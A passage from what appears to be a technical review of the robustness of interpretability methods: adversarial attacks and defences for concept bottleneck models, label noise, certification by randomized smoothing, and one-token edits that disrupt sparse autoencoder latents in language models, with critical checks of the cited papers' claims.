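$L_Y$ is the error in the label, $L_C$ is the error in the concepts, and $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the weight of each term. The inner search looks for the altered image on which the concept predictions are worst. The outer step then adjusts the model to predict the correct concepts for both that image and the original. Unlike the attacks, the inner search doesn't have to preserve the label.

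The defence cut erasure on the jointly trained bird model from 66% to 32%, and to 23% with hybrid training. On knees, erasure fell to 1% and stayed there when the pixel limit doubled. Either those concepts are now very stable, or the defended model's gradients no longer help the search find changes that erase them. A search without gradients would help show which. For introduction on birds, the defended hybrid model's rate is 23% in one results table and 7% in another, with the same limit.

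On birds, the defence makes the model's explanations more stable but less accurate. The label error rose from 19% with ordinary joint training to 27–28% with the defence, and the concept error rose from 13% to 18–19%. With 112 concepts, that means about 20 wrong concepts per unattacked photograph, compared with 15 for the joint model and 8 for the sequential one. Sinha and colleagues describe the errors of the defended and ordinary models as similar, which holds for digits but not for birds.

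The inner search also makes training much slower. An ordinary training step makes one forward and backward pass through the network. Finding the altered image in $k$ search steps adds $k$ more of these passes, and learning from it adds another, so each training step takes about $k + 2$ times as long. With ten search steps, a model that normally trains in five hours would need about 60 hours. Sinha and colleagues report neither $k$ nor the training time.

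### Wrong concept labels in the training data

The mistakes people make when labeling the training images threaten the concept layer, as attackers do. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, simulated such mistakes by flipping each concept label in CUB with a fixed probability and retraining the model. With 20% of the labels flipped, species accuracy fell from 74.3% to about 50%. With 40% flipped, it fell to 4.0%, although the model still predicted 85.4% of the concepts correctly.

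Flipping labels lowers accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if its accuracy drops by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts met this definition. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for susceptible concepts and 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the species label were all susceptible.

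A simple mechanism might explain this pattern. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of the photographs. After 40% of the labels flip, the data mark it as present in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 42% of them. A model that can't distinguish those photographs from the rest makes the fewest errors on these labels by always predicting "absent". Its predictions are then correct for 90% of the photographs but miss the concept in every bird that has it, including the species that the concept helps to identify.

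Park and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for model weights at which the training error stays low even if the weights shift slightly. This is also a min-max problem, but the inner search is over the weights instead of the pixels, and a single gradient step approximates it. Each training step therefore needs two gradient computations, which roughly doubles the training time. The second remedy is for a person to correct the concept values the model is least certain about. Identifying the susceptible concepts directly would require a model trained on clean labels, so Park and colleagues use uncertainty as a substitute.

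At 20% noise, the new training method alone raised species accuracy from about 50% to 54%. Correcting five concepts per photograph raised it to 71% without the new method and to 75% with it. The 75% is slightly above the accuracy of a clean model without corrections. Most of the gain comes from the corrections, which take an expert's time for every image. At 40% noise, the new method with ten corrections per photograph reached only 12.4%. Correcting every concept in an ordinarily trained model gave an accuracy of 53.1%, so the part that turns concepts into labels must have learned the wrong weights too.

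### Concept predictions that depend on the wrong pixels

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn to predict a concept from the wrong part of the image. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* with simple images of triangles and squares, where the shape on the left gives no information about the shape on the right. They used gradient search to alter only the pixels outside the region that a concept describes. If a model used only the pixels inside that region, its prediction would not change.

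The networks in their main comparison predicted every concept correctly on normal images. Yet the search changed the concept values by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. With adversarial training, the values still changed by 0.6 to 0.9. The test is harsh because it doesn't limit how far the other pixels may change, and the altered images can look nothing like the training data.

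A milder test on bird photographs gave a similar result. Blacking out the part of the bird that a concept describes changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The model often infers the colour of a hidden tail from the head or body. This is reasonable for birds, but it means users can't take "grey tail" as evidence that a grey tail is visible in the photograph. It may also help an attacker, who can change the tail concept by altering pixels anywhere on the bird.

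The relations between concepts can also be unstable. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) studied concept activation vectors and concept embedding models, a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. For each of CUB's 112 concepts, they found the three other concepts with the most similar vectors, then retrained with a new random seed and counted how many of the three stayed the same.

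The average overlap was 0.01 for concept activation vectors and 0.03 for concept embeddings. Choosing three of the 111 other concepts at random would give about 0.03, so "grey wing" was no more likely to keep its neighbours than by chance. On coloured digits, where each colour always goes with one digit, the overlaps were 1.00 and 0.87. The measure is strict, since a tiny shift can reorder concepts that are almost equally similar, and it doesn't test whether the predicted concepts change. Still, the low overlaps mean that a user shouldn't infer much from which bird concepts lie close together in one trained model. Including retraining, the study took 200 to 300 hours of GPU time.

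### A formula for the smallest concept change

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reverses Sinha and colleagues' attack by changing the label while keeping the predicted concepts the same. In a strict bottleneck, identical concept values give an identical label, so this attack can work only if the values shift without crossing the prediction threshold.

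Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, asks how far the concept values must move before the label changes. If the label is a linear function of the concepts, a formula gives this distance without a search. *Interpretable but Fragile?* examines a separate question, whether a bottleneck makes the label more robust than an ordinary classifier's.

Let $c$ be the list of concept values, and let each class $i$ have the score $w_i \cdot c + b_i$. The model currently predicts class $y$, which leads a rival class $t$ by the margin

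$$m = (w_y - w_t)\cdot c + b_y - b_t$$

A change $\delta$ to the concepts closes the gap when $(w_t - w_y)\cdot\delta = m$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $\delta$ must have a length of at least $m / \|w_t - w_y\|$. It reaches this minimum when it points in the same direction as $w_t - w_y$:

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y)$$

A slightly longer change in the same direction flips the label. Geometrically, the formula gives the shortest path from a point to a plane. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derived the same formula for changes to pixels. If there are several rival classes, the tester computes the distance to the boundary with each one and takes the smallest.

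In an example with invented weights, the zebra score is 3 × "striped" and the horse score is 4 × "brown". A picture with "striped" at 0.8 and "brown" at 0.1 scores 2.4 for zebra and 0.4 for horse, a margin of 2. The horse weights minus the zebra weights are (−3, 4), a vector of length 5, so the smallest concept change that ties the two classes has length 2/5 = 0.4. That change is 2/25 × (−3, 4) = (−0.24, 0.32), which moves "striped" to 0.56 and "brown" to 0.42, where both classes score 1.68.

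For $K$ concepts, the calculation takes $O(K)$ operations per rival. With 312 concepts and 15 classes, that is fewer than 10,000 multiplications per image once the concept values are known, whereas one pass through a typical image network takes over a billion. The measure therefore adds little enough computation to use at every step of training. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, uses it this way by adding a training term that favours a larger minimum change.

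### The claimed rise from 0.46 to over 4,200

Sridhar trained models on 15 species from CUB, using 312 concepts with values between 0 and 1. The table shows some results for increasing weights of the new term.

| Weight of the term | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence raises the smallest change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the baseline, but these two results come from different models. The model that stays close to the baseline's accuracy has a smallest change of 14.30, and the model with a smallest change of 4,249.58 loses more than ten percentage points of accuracy.

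The larger figure also cannot be the size of the smallest change that flips a label. The two most distant concept lists, all zeros and all ones, are √312, or about 17.7, apart. Replacing one bird's concept values with those of a bird the model labels differently always flips the label, so the smallest change is at most 17.7. Such a bird must exist, because a model that gave every bird the same label could not be 61.6% accurate on 15 species.

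Even 14.30 looks too high for an average. If one bird keeps its label under any change shorter than $r_1$, and a bird with a different label keeps its own under any change shorter than $r_2$, the two must be at least $r_1 + r_2$ apart. If we pair birds with different labels, the average can therefore be at most half of 17.7, or about 8.8.

The formula can give a very large distance for a single rival because it doesn't keep the concepts between 0 and 1. Suppose the zebra score is 0.003 × "striped" + 1 and the horse score is 0.004 × "brown". For the picture above, the margin is about 1.002 and the weights differ by a vector of length 0.005, so the formula gives a distance of about 200. But no allowed values of the two concepts would make the horse score higher, so the concepts no longer affect which of the two classes the model picks. SPECTRA's extra term rewards such solutions, because shrinking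 the differences between the class weights increases the reported distance.

Sridhar's algorithm also has a second formula, which it returns by default and which may inflate the results further. This formula requires the target class to beat every other class by the same small amount, so all the others must tie. That usually takes a larger change than putting the target first.

### From concept changes to pixel changes

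An attacker changes pixels, so a larger concept distance helps only if it makes images harder to attack. Sridhar assumes that the concept values never change by more than $L$ times as much as the image, so a concept change of length $d$ needs an image change of length at least $d/L$. This lower bound is correct, but Sridhar doesn't measure $L$, which the defence could increase. If $L$ were 100, even the greatest possible concept change, 17.7, would guarantee an image change of only 0.177.

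Sridhar's main theorem is the stronger claim that if one concept change is longer than another, the image change it needs is also longer, by at least the difference divided by $L$. Lower bounds on the lengths of the two image changes can't establish this, because either required change may be far longer than its bound.

A model with two pixels and two concepts is a counterexample to the theorem. The first concept is 0.1 times the first pixel, and the second concept equals the second pixel, so $L = 1$ and the model meets all the theorem's conditions. Raising the first concept by 0.1 requires a pixel change of 1, while raising the second by 0.2 requires a pixel change of only 0.2. The larger concept change needs the smaller image change, which contradicts the theorem.

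The direct evidence on pixels consists of two photographs in which an attack changes the ordinary model's label but not SPECTRA's. A proper test with the DeepFool algorithm would not take long. DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image, applies the distance formula to the pixels, changes the image accordingly, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total change is an upper bound on the length of the smallest change that would alter the label. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds per photograph for GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, so 500 photographs would have taken them less than seven minutes.

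## Comparing bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers on generated images

A bottleneck might make the label itself harder to attack, since everything the model uses from the image has to pass through a short list of concepts. In *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this. They trained three networks with identical layers on the CUB birds, including a middle layer of 112 units. In a sequential and a joint bottleneck, those units were trained to match the concept labels. In the third network, an ordinary classifier, the units had no such constraint. They then used gradient search to find pixel changes that made each network misclassify the bird.

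The ordinary classifier was the most accurate on unaltered photographs and under the weakest attacks, which could change each pixel by at most 0.0005 to 0.001. When the limit was 0.005 (just over one of 255 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1), the sequential bottleneck was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary classifier and 9.0 points more accurate than the joint bottleneck. But after adversarial training, the ordinary classifier beat both bottlenecks by about 9%.

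Rasheed and colleagues also try to derive the advantage mathematically, but their derivation doesn't show that training on concept labels makes a model's gradient smaller. By the chain rule, the gradient of a bottleneck's output is the gradient of the concept part multiplied by the gradient of the label part. They expect this product to be small because the concept part discards irrelevant detail. But their ordinary classifier consists of the same two parts, so its gradient is the same kind of product, and any difference must come from training.

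Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found the concepts fragile, because attacks could change them without changing the label. Both findings can be true of the same model, because one concerns the label and the other the concepts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that much of the dispute comes from mixing up different measures and different kinds of applied change. They compared a bottleneck model with an ordinary classifier on generated images, which let them vary both the measure and the change.

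### A generator with concept switches

An image generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into a picture. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) inserts a small network into the middle of a trained generator. This network's first half converts the generator's activations into concept values, and its second half converts them back into activations for the remaining layers. Each yes-or-no concept has two numbers, one for its presence and one for its absence. If "black wing" has the pair (2, −1), swapping the numbers to (−1, 2) should produce a similar bird without black wings.

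This lets Zhang and colleagues alter an image in two ways. They can add noise to the latent code, which changes the image gradually, or switch a random set of named concepts. They then give the same altered image to both classifiers. The ordinary classifier is a ResNet-50. The bottleneck model is built post hoc by freezing a trained ResNet-50, computing concept values from directions similar to CAVs, and training a new final layer on those values. Rasheed and colleagues instead trained the whole network, so the new experiment does not directly retest their models.

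Three measures describe the effect of a change. Let $c$ be the generator's concept values, $C_i(c)$ the yes-or-no state of concept $i$, $x$ the image, $f$ the classifier and $r$ the part of the bottleneck model that predicts concepts. A tilde marks the altered version.

$$\text{CFR} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \mathbb{1}[C_i(c) \ne C_i(\tilde c)]\Big], \quad \text{PFR} = \mathbb{P}[f(x) \ne f(\tilde x)], \quad \text{DFS} = \mathbb{E}\,\|r(x) - r(\tilde x)\|_2$$

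The concept flip rate (CFR) is the average number of concepts that change in the generator. For switches, it equals the number of switches. The prediction flip rate (PFR) is the share of images whose label changes. Decision function sensitivity (DFS) is the average distance that the bottleneck's concept values move. If they go from (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the distance is 0.5.

Only DFS measures the explanation. It can't replace a search for changes that disrupt the concepts but keep the label, because it is an average and includes images whose label changed.

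### What random changes did to the labels

Zhang and colleagues used 15 concepts for CUB's 200 species and 18 for RIVAL-10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten broad classes. They kept only generated images that both classifiers labelled the same way, and used the shared label as the reference. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that label, which could be wrong. The table gives averages for CUB over five random subsets of 200 images.

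| Change | Concepts changed (CFR) | Labels changed, ordinary | Labels changed, bottleneck | DFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% | 1.28 |
| Latent noise, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% | 3.26 |
| Latent noise, $\epsilon = 0.8$ | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% | 4.84 |
| 1 switch | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% | 1.87 |
| 5 switches | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% | 3.61 |
| 10 switches | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 4.46 |

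The bottleneck model changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier in all nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, by 0.5 to 4.4 percentage points. Testing nine differences raises the chance that one looks significant by luck, so they applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight, and so on. Only the difference at five switches stayed significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032.

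The other differences may not be zero. All five subsets come from the same pool of generated images, so the test measures whether the models differ on that pool. Running the models on the whole pool would show this directly, and using fifty subsets instead of five would probably make most of the differences significant. The test can't show whether the gap would persist with a retrained classifier or generator, which is the more important uncertainty.

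A low flip rate is also not clearly good. Changing a bird's wing colour or adding strong latent noise may produce a picture of another species, and a classifier that kept its label would then be wrong. Comparing the models is still useful because both receive the same pictures, but a flip rate of 90% doesn't mean that the classifier misclassified 90% of them.

The number of changed concepts predicts label changes poorly. Noise at $\epsilon = 0.3$ altered about two concepts but changed nearly as many labels as five switches did. DFS follows the bottleneck's label changes more closely, as expected, because the bottleneck computes the label from the same concept values.

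RIVAL-10 was too easy to reveal a difference between the models. Even at $\epsilon = 0.8$, the noise altered an average of 8.4 of the 18 concepts but changed only 0.02% of labels in either model. Ten switches changed 6.2% of labels for the ordinary classifier and 6.1% for the bottleneck. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the large differences between the classes. BigGAN, the generator they used for RIVAL-10, may also contribute, because it normally takes the class as a separate input that latent noise does not change.

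They also tested PixPNet, which labels an image by how closely its parts match learned prototypes, on generated bird images. PixPNet changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier in all four settings, for example 28.7% against 24.0% under weak latent noise, so the small disadvantage is not limited to concept bottlenecks. *Birds look like cars* (2025) considers a different threat, in which an attacker manipulates what a prototype stands for. It suggests that bottlenecks are safer than prototype networks because training with concept labels prevents an attacker from doing the same to a concept.

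### Under attack, the order depends on the space

To look for the worst case, Zhang and colleagues used APGD, a gradient search that adjusts its own step size, on the generator and classifier together. They used it to change either the latent code or the concept values. The table shows the share of images that kept their label, for the original models and for smoothed versions that use the most common prediction across noisy copies.

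| Attack and size | Ordinary | Bottleneck | Ordinary, smoothed | Bottleneck, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent code, 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept values, 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concept values, 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The bottleneck withstood latent attacks better than the ordinary classifier did, but concept attacks worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck filters out some irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new target. This would explain how one research team could find bottlenecks robust and another fragile.

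The evidence for the second half is weaker. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 images, so the three-point gap under the larger concept attack amounts to six images. The 11.5-point gap under the smaller attack is harder to attribute to chance.

The latent result has a different weakness, which is that the attack's search may have worked less well on the bottleneck. Random latent noise changed the bottleneck's label more often than the ordinary classifier's, while the latent attack changed it less often. A model can be worse on average and better in the worst case, but a second search without gradients could check whether that explains the result.

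### Similar classes and longer concept lists

To make RIVAL-10 harder, Zhang and colleagues added ImageNet classes that a language model had picked as similar or dissimilar to the original ten, but kept the same 18 concepts. With ten similar classes added, latent noise at $\epsilon = 0.5$ changed 9.9% of the ordinary classifier's labels and 7.4% of the bottleneck's. With ten dissimilar classes, it changed 0.6% of the ordinary classifier's labels and 0.8% of the bottleneck's.

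They infer that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other, but their own additional results contradict this. When they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, another image network, in the test with ten similar classes, the same noise changed 9.1% of the ordinary classifier's labels and 12.2% of the bottleneck's. The bottleneck also did slightly worse on the CUB birds, which are similar to each other too. Similar classes made labels less stable with both networks, but in that test the bottleneck helped only with ResNet-50.

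For the original ten classes, they also extended the concept list from 18 to 27 and 36, using concepts a language model proposed. With 27 concepts, ten switches changed 9.29% of the bottleneck's labels and 9.42% of the ordinary classifier's. With 36, they changed 3.11% and 2.65%. The gap with 27 concepts is much smaller than the standard deviation between subsets, which is almost one percentage point. The gap with 36 is larger than the standard deviation of about 0.2 points, but still under half a point.

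The ordinary classifier doesn't use a concept list, yet its flip rate fell from 9.42% to 2.65% when the list grew from 27 to 36 concepts. The longer list must therefore have changed the pictures. Each list needs its own concept layer in the generator, and switching ten concepts changes 37% of the shorter list but only 28% of the longer one. Much of the apparent effect of vocabulary size comes from this change in the test. Rasheed and colleagues avoided the problem by attacking pixels while they added concepts to a handwritten digit task. They also found no steady trend in the joint bottleneck's accuracy under attack, which rose and fell as the list grew.

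### Certifying the label in latent space

Zhang and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to certify the labels. For latent changes, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the code, generate many pictures, and take the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this label stays the same for any change shorter than

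$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$p_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the votes, $p_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.146. The proof is based on the classifier that would lose the most votes when the starting point moves. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and the formula gives the distance at which even its majority would change.

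At $\sigma = 0.10$ on CUB, the smoothed ordinary classifier gave the reference label for 81.7% of images, and the average radius for those images was 0.103. The bottleneck's figures were 77.2% and 0.092. The ordinary classifier had the larger average radius at all four noise levels, although the bottleneck gave the reference label slightly more often at the lowest level.

A certified radius of 0.10 appears to be much smaller than the $\epsilon = 0.1$ used in the random tests. $\epsilon$ seems to describe the noise in each number, although the paper defines it as a limit on the total length of the change. In the comparison with PixPNet, noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 in every number changed 39.2% of the ordinary classifier's labels, close to the 42.2% changed at $\epsilon = 0.1$. In a code of 512 numbers, the usual size for the StyleGAN generator used for the birds, that noise has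 a total length of about 2.3, more than 20 times the certified radius. The attack sizes probably also apply to each number separately. Otherwise, an attack of size 0.01 could not have changed two-thirds of the smoothed ordinary classifier's labels, since most of its certified radii are larger than 0.01.

On RIVAL-10, the number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 noisy pictures get the same label, the true share could be slightly below 100%. The study uses a 95% confidence level and divides the 5% error allowance among the bounds for ten classes, so $p_A$, the lower bound on that share, can be at most 0.994. This caps the radius at about 2.51$\sigma$. With 27 concepts and $\sigma = 0.10$, the average radius was 0.2513 for the ordinary classifier and 0.2511 for the bottleneck, so nearly every image had reached the cap. A hundred times as many samples would raise the cap only to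 about 3.8$\sigma$.

### Certifying the label against concept switches

Gaussian noise doesn't suit concepts that are either on or off, so the second certificate flips each concept independently with probability $\rho$ and takes a vote over the predictions for the resulting images. The certified radius is the largest number of additional flips that cannot change the winning class.

Suppose $\rho = 0.2$ and an attacker switches "black wing". The wing concept has its original state in 80% of the noisy pictures before the attack, but only 20% afterwards. If a label wins 95% of the votes before the attack, then in the worst case it wins every picture in the original state and 75% of the others. Its share after the attack is then 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.80, which is still a majority, so no single switch can change the result. For several switches, the same calculation groups the pictures by how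 many of the attacked concepts the noise has flipped.

The guarantee is harder to obtain with less noise. At $\rho = 0.05$, a label needs more than 97.4% of the votes to be guaranteed against one switch, assuming the runner-up could receive all the rest. On CUB, a single switch changed over 40% of labels, so almost no image qualified. The average radius was between 0.001 and 0.009 switches across both models and all noise levels, which is too close to zero to rank the models.

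Yet both smoothed models agreed with the reference label on every CUB image at $\rho = 0.05$. With 15 concepts, the noise switches nothing in $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of the pictures, and those votes nearly guarantee that the original label wins. On RIVAL-10, the sample size is again too small, since 1,000 samples at $\rho = 0.05$ cannot give any image a radius above one switch, and both models scored exactly 1.000.

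Both certificates cover only the smoothed model's label, so the concepts a bottleneck lists as its explanation could change completely within the certified radius. To certify the list, a tester could take a separate vote on whether each concept is present, as Anani and colleagues do for important pixels. The same noisy pictures could be used for every concept, but guaranteeing all 112 concepts at once would require wider error margins than guaranteeing one.

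The certificates also cover only images that the generator can make. An attacker who edits a photograph's pixels can usually produce images that the generator cannot, including those in Rasheed and colleagues' attacks. Zhang and colleagues state this limit and say that their results do not replace tests on pixels.

### Four million pictures, or 575 per image

The latent-space certificates require 1,000 samples for each combination of 200 images, five subsets and four noise levels, which comes to 4 million generated pictures per model. Three values of $\rho$ add another 3 million. The two models can share the pictures, but each has to classify all of them.

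According to the appendix, one RTX 4090 graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough, with peak use of about 5 GB, but it gives no running times. It also lists the number of changes in the concept test as 4 × 1,000 × 100 = 1,600,000, although that product is 400,000. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's timings allow a rough estimate. They needed 110 seconds on an older card to certify one photograph with a ResNet-50 and 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, classifying 4 million pictures would take about 73 minutes, plus the time to generate them. Using 100,000 copies per image, as they did, would take about five days.

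Testing up to three concept switches doesn't require sampling. Fifteen concepts allow 15 single switches, 105 pairs and 455 triples, or 575 combinations. Generating them all takes fewer pictures than the 1,000 samples and gives an answer for the original classifier with no smoothing and no chance of error, provided the generator always produces the same picture from the same values. For RIVAL-10's 18 concepts, the total is 987. Sampling becomes worthwhile only for larger numbers of switches.

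### Whether a switch changes the named concept

All the results for switches assume that switching "black wing" changes the wings and little else. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this for their own ten-concept generator of CUB birds. For each concept, they took 5,000 latent codes whose pictures lacked it, swapped the concept's pair of numbers, and used a separate classifier to check whether the new pictures showed it. The classifier found the concept in only 10.5% of cases. Adjusting the activations by gradient search instead raised the share to 65.1%, but Zhang and colleagues describe their switches as swaps.

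Their own generator has 15 concepts and may work better. But the concept flip rate can't show whether it does, because it is calculated from the concept values inside the generator, not from the picture. If most swaps fail to produce the named concept, yet one swap changes the species label in over 40% of pictures, the classifiers must often be responding to something else. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that switching a face to "smiling" might also change its hair colour, but they did not measure such side effects.

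Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, made more reliable changes but used much more computation. To draw a blue jay with a yellow crown, they generated it alongside a bird for which a yellow crown is easy to draw. Early in generation, they averaged the two pictures' noise estimates wherever these were similar, then gradually let the pictures separate. They made 500 candidates for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, had a vision-language model check the attribute, and kept the best 50. People then checked samples and removed unreliable combinations, which left 38,400 pictures of 33 species. In the human checks, 98.9% of the attributes were correct.

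Bottlenecks often missed these changes. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time, a joint bottleneck 34.3%, and the best model, a concept embedding model, 45.7%. Guessing would give 50%, though a model that usually predicts "absent" would score lower on this measure without being worse overall. The joint bottleneck also predicted that the removed attribute was still present in 46% of the pictures, although it predicted 96.9% of the concepts correctly on ordinary CUB test photographs. Bader and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks tend to recognise the species and then predict its usual concepts.

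Such a model could do well on DFS, because its concept values would barely change when a real crown changed colour. SUB has no matching picture of the same bird with its original crown, so testers can't compute flip rates or DFS from it directly. If they generated those pairs, they could check whether the concept values change when the named part of the bird changes and stay the same when it doesn't.

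## Sparse autoencoders in language models

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts in advance, so a tester can change a bird's crown in an image and check the model's value for that concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of latents, so its robustness has to be tested in two ways. Small changes to a text's wording should leave the active latents mostly unchanged, and retraining the SAE with a new random seed should produce a similar dictionary.

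### Edit distance as a stand-in for meaning

Li and colleagues define fragility using an imagined function that gives the true concepts in any text. An SAE is fragile if texts with similar true concepts activate very different latents, or if texts with very different true concepts activate similar latents. Since nobody has this function, they search over texts and measure how far apart two texts are by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Their searches have two objectives:

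$$\max_{x'} d_z(x, x') \quad \text{or} \quad \min_{x'} d_z(x', t), \qquad \text{with } d_x(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original text, $x'$ the altered one, $t$ an unrelated target text, $d_x$ the edit distance, and $d_z$ the distance between the active latents. The untargeted search, on the left, looks for a small edit that changes the latents as much as possible, while the targeted search looks for one that makes them resemble those of $t$.

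The distance $d_z$ between two texts is one minus their overlap, where the overlap is the share of the $k$ most active latents that they have in common. Suppose the five most active latents for a headline stand for "company", "sales", "decline", "month" and "news", and after an edit they stand for "company", "sport", "injury", "month" and "news". Three of the five latents are the same, so the overlap is 0.6 and the distance is 0.4.

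To connect edits with meaning, Li and colleagues assume that there are positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$ such that

$$L_1\, d_x \le d_c \le L_2\, d_x$$

where $d_c$ is the distance between the true concepts of two texts. Replacing "film" with "movie" is one edit and hardly changes the meaning, so $L_1$ must be close to zero. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a review is also one edit, but it reverses the verdict, so $L_2$ must be large. If the synonym changed the meaning by 0.01 on some scale and the reversal changed it by 5, the assumption would only tell us that a one-token edit changes the meaning by something between 0.01 and 5. A large change in the latents after one edit may therefore be correct.

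The targeted search relies less on this assumption because the target comes from a different category than the original. For a business headline, the target is a sports headline; for a positive film review, it is a negative one; and for a sentence about art, it is a sentence about science. Known labels, rather than edit counts, show that the original and the target differ in meaning. The search still assumes that one edit preserves most of the original meaning.

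### What one changed token does

Li and colleagues tested SAEs with up to 131,000 latents on three open language models, Gemma 2 in two sizes and Llama 3 8B. They added a short phrase to each sentence to prompt the model for what it was about, and used the activations at the last token. Each edit replaced one token or added one at the end, and they ran a separate search for every position.

The untargeted search left an overlap of roughly 20–30% with the original top latents, and the targeted search nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target text. Before any edit, the original and target texts shared less than 30% of their top latents (35% for the smaller Gemma model), because Li and colleagues selected pairs below this limit. After one changed token, a text can therefore share about as few top latents with its original version as with a text on another subject.

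In one example from the news data, changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about a runner from 27.1% to 61.3%. Part of this rise may be justified, because "defenses" is a common word in sports reports. In another example, replacing "Depot" with a programming term in "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" reduced the headline's overlap with the original to 23.8%. This drop of about three-quarters seems too large, because the edit removes the company's name but the headline is still about disappointing profits.

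The published figures are averages over positions. A worst-case test would keep only the most damaging position for each text. This would require no further computation and could only make the SAEs look more fragile.

The searches could also switch individual latents on or off. They succeeded for more than 60% of the selected latents, and for about 90% when the aim was to turn an active latent off. They consistently failed only at activating the lowest-valued latents without a target text. Li and colleagues suspect that many of these latents are dead, meaning no input activates them.

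As a check that doesn't depend on edit distance, a language model wrote 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The average overlap with the original's top latents was between 66% and 73%, so a harmless change of wording removes about 30% of them. However, none of the individually selected latents switched on or off. Those selected for the deactivation test were the strongest in each text, so the synonyms must have replaced weaker ones. Someone who reads only the few strongest latents would probably notice much less change than the overlap suggests.

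### Whether the autoencoder or the language model is fragile

An SAE's encoder is a fixed calculation, so the latents change only if the language model's activations do, but a very small change in activations can be enough to change the explanation. If an explanation lists only the strongest latent, and the top two have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, lowering the first by 0.02 replaces the whole explanation. Here the SAE magnifies a tiny change. If the activations have changed a lot, the language model itself is fragile, and the new latents may describe its new state accurately.

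To separate these cases, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect each data set's broad topic from the language model's activations. One probe detected whether a headline was about business. They then applied each probe to 600 altered texts. The share of texts in which the probe missed the topic rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, so the topic was nearly always still detectable. Li and colleagues conclude that their edits do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

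The probes support a narrower conclusion because each one measures a single direction among thousands, and the activations could move a long way in the other directions without affecting that measurement. The results for different layers also suggest that the language model contributes to the vulnerability. Untargeted searches worked better in deeper layers, which Li and colleagues attribute to small input changes causing disproportionate changes in the activations.

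A more direct test would measure how far the activations moved, then calculate the overlap on the same activations with random directions in place of the learned dictionary. If the overlap fell just as far, the learned dictionary would not be the cause. Until someone runs this test, the results show that the combination of language model, SAE and top-$k$ list is fragile, but not how much each part contributes.

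### 96,000 evaluations for one pair of texts

At each position, the targeted search runs for 30 iterations. Each iteration uses a gradient to list 300 promising tokens, draws 200 candidates from the list, calculates the overlap for each, and keeps the best one found so far. A text of 15 tokens has 15 positions for a replacement and one for an addition. The cost for one pair of texts is

$$30 \times 200 \times 16 = 96{,}000 \text{ evaluations}$$

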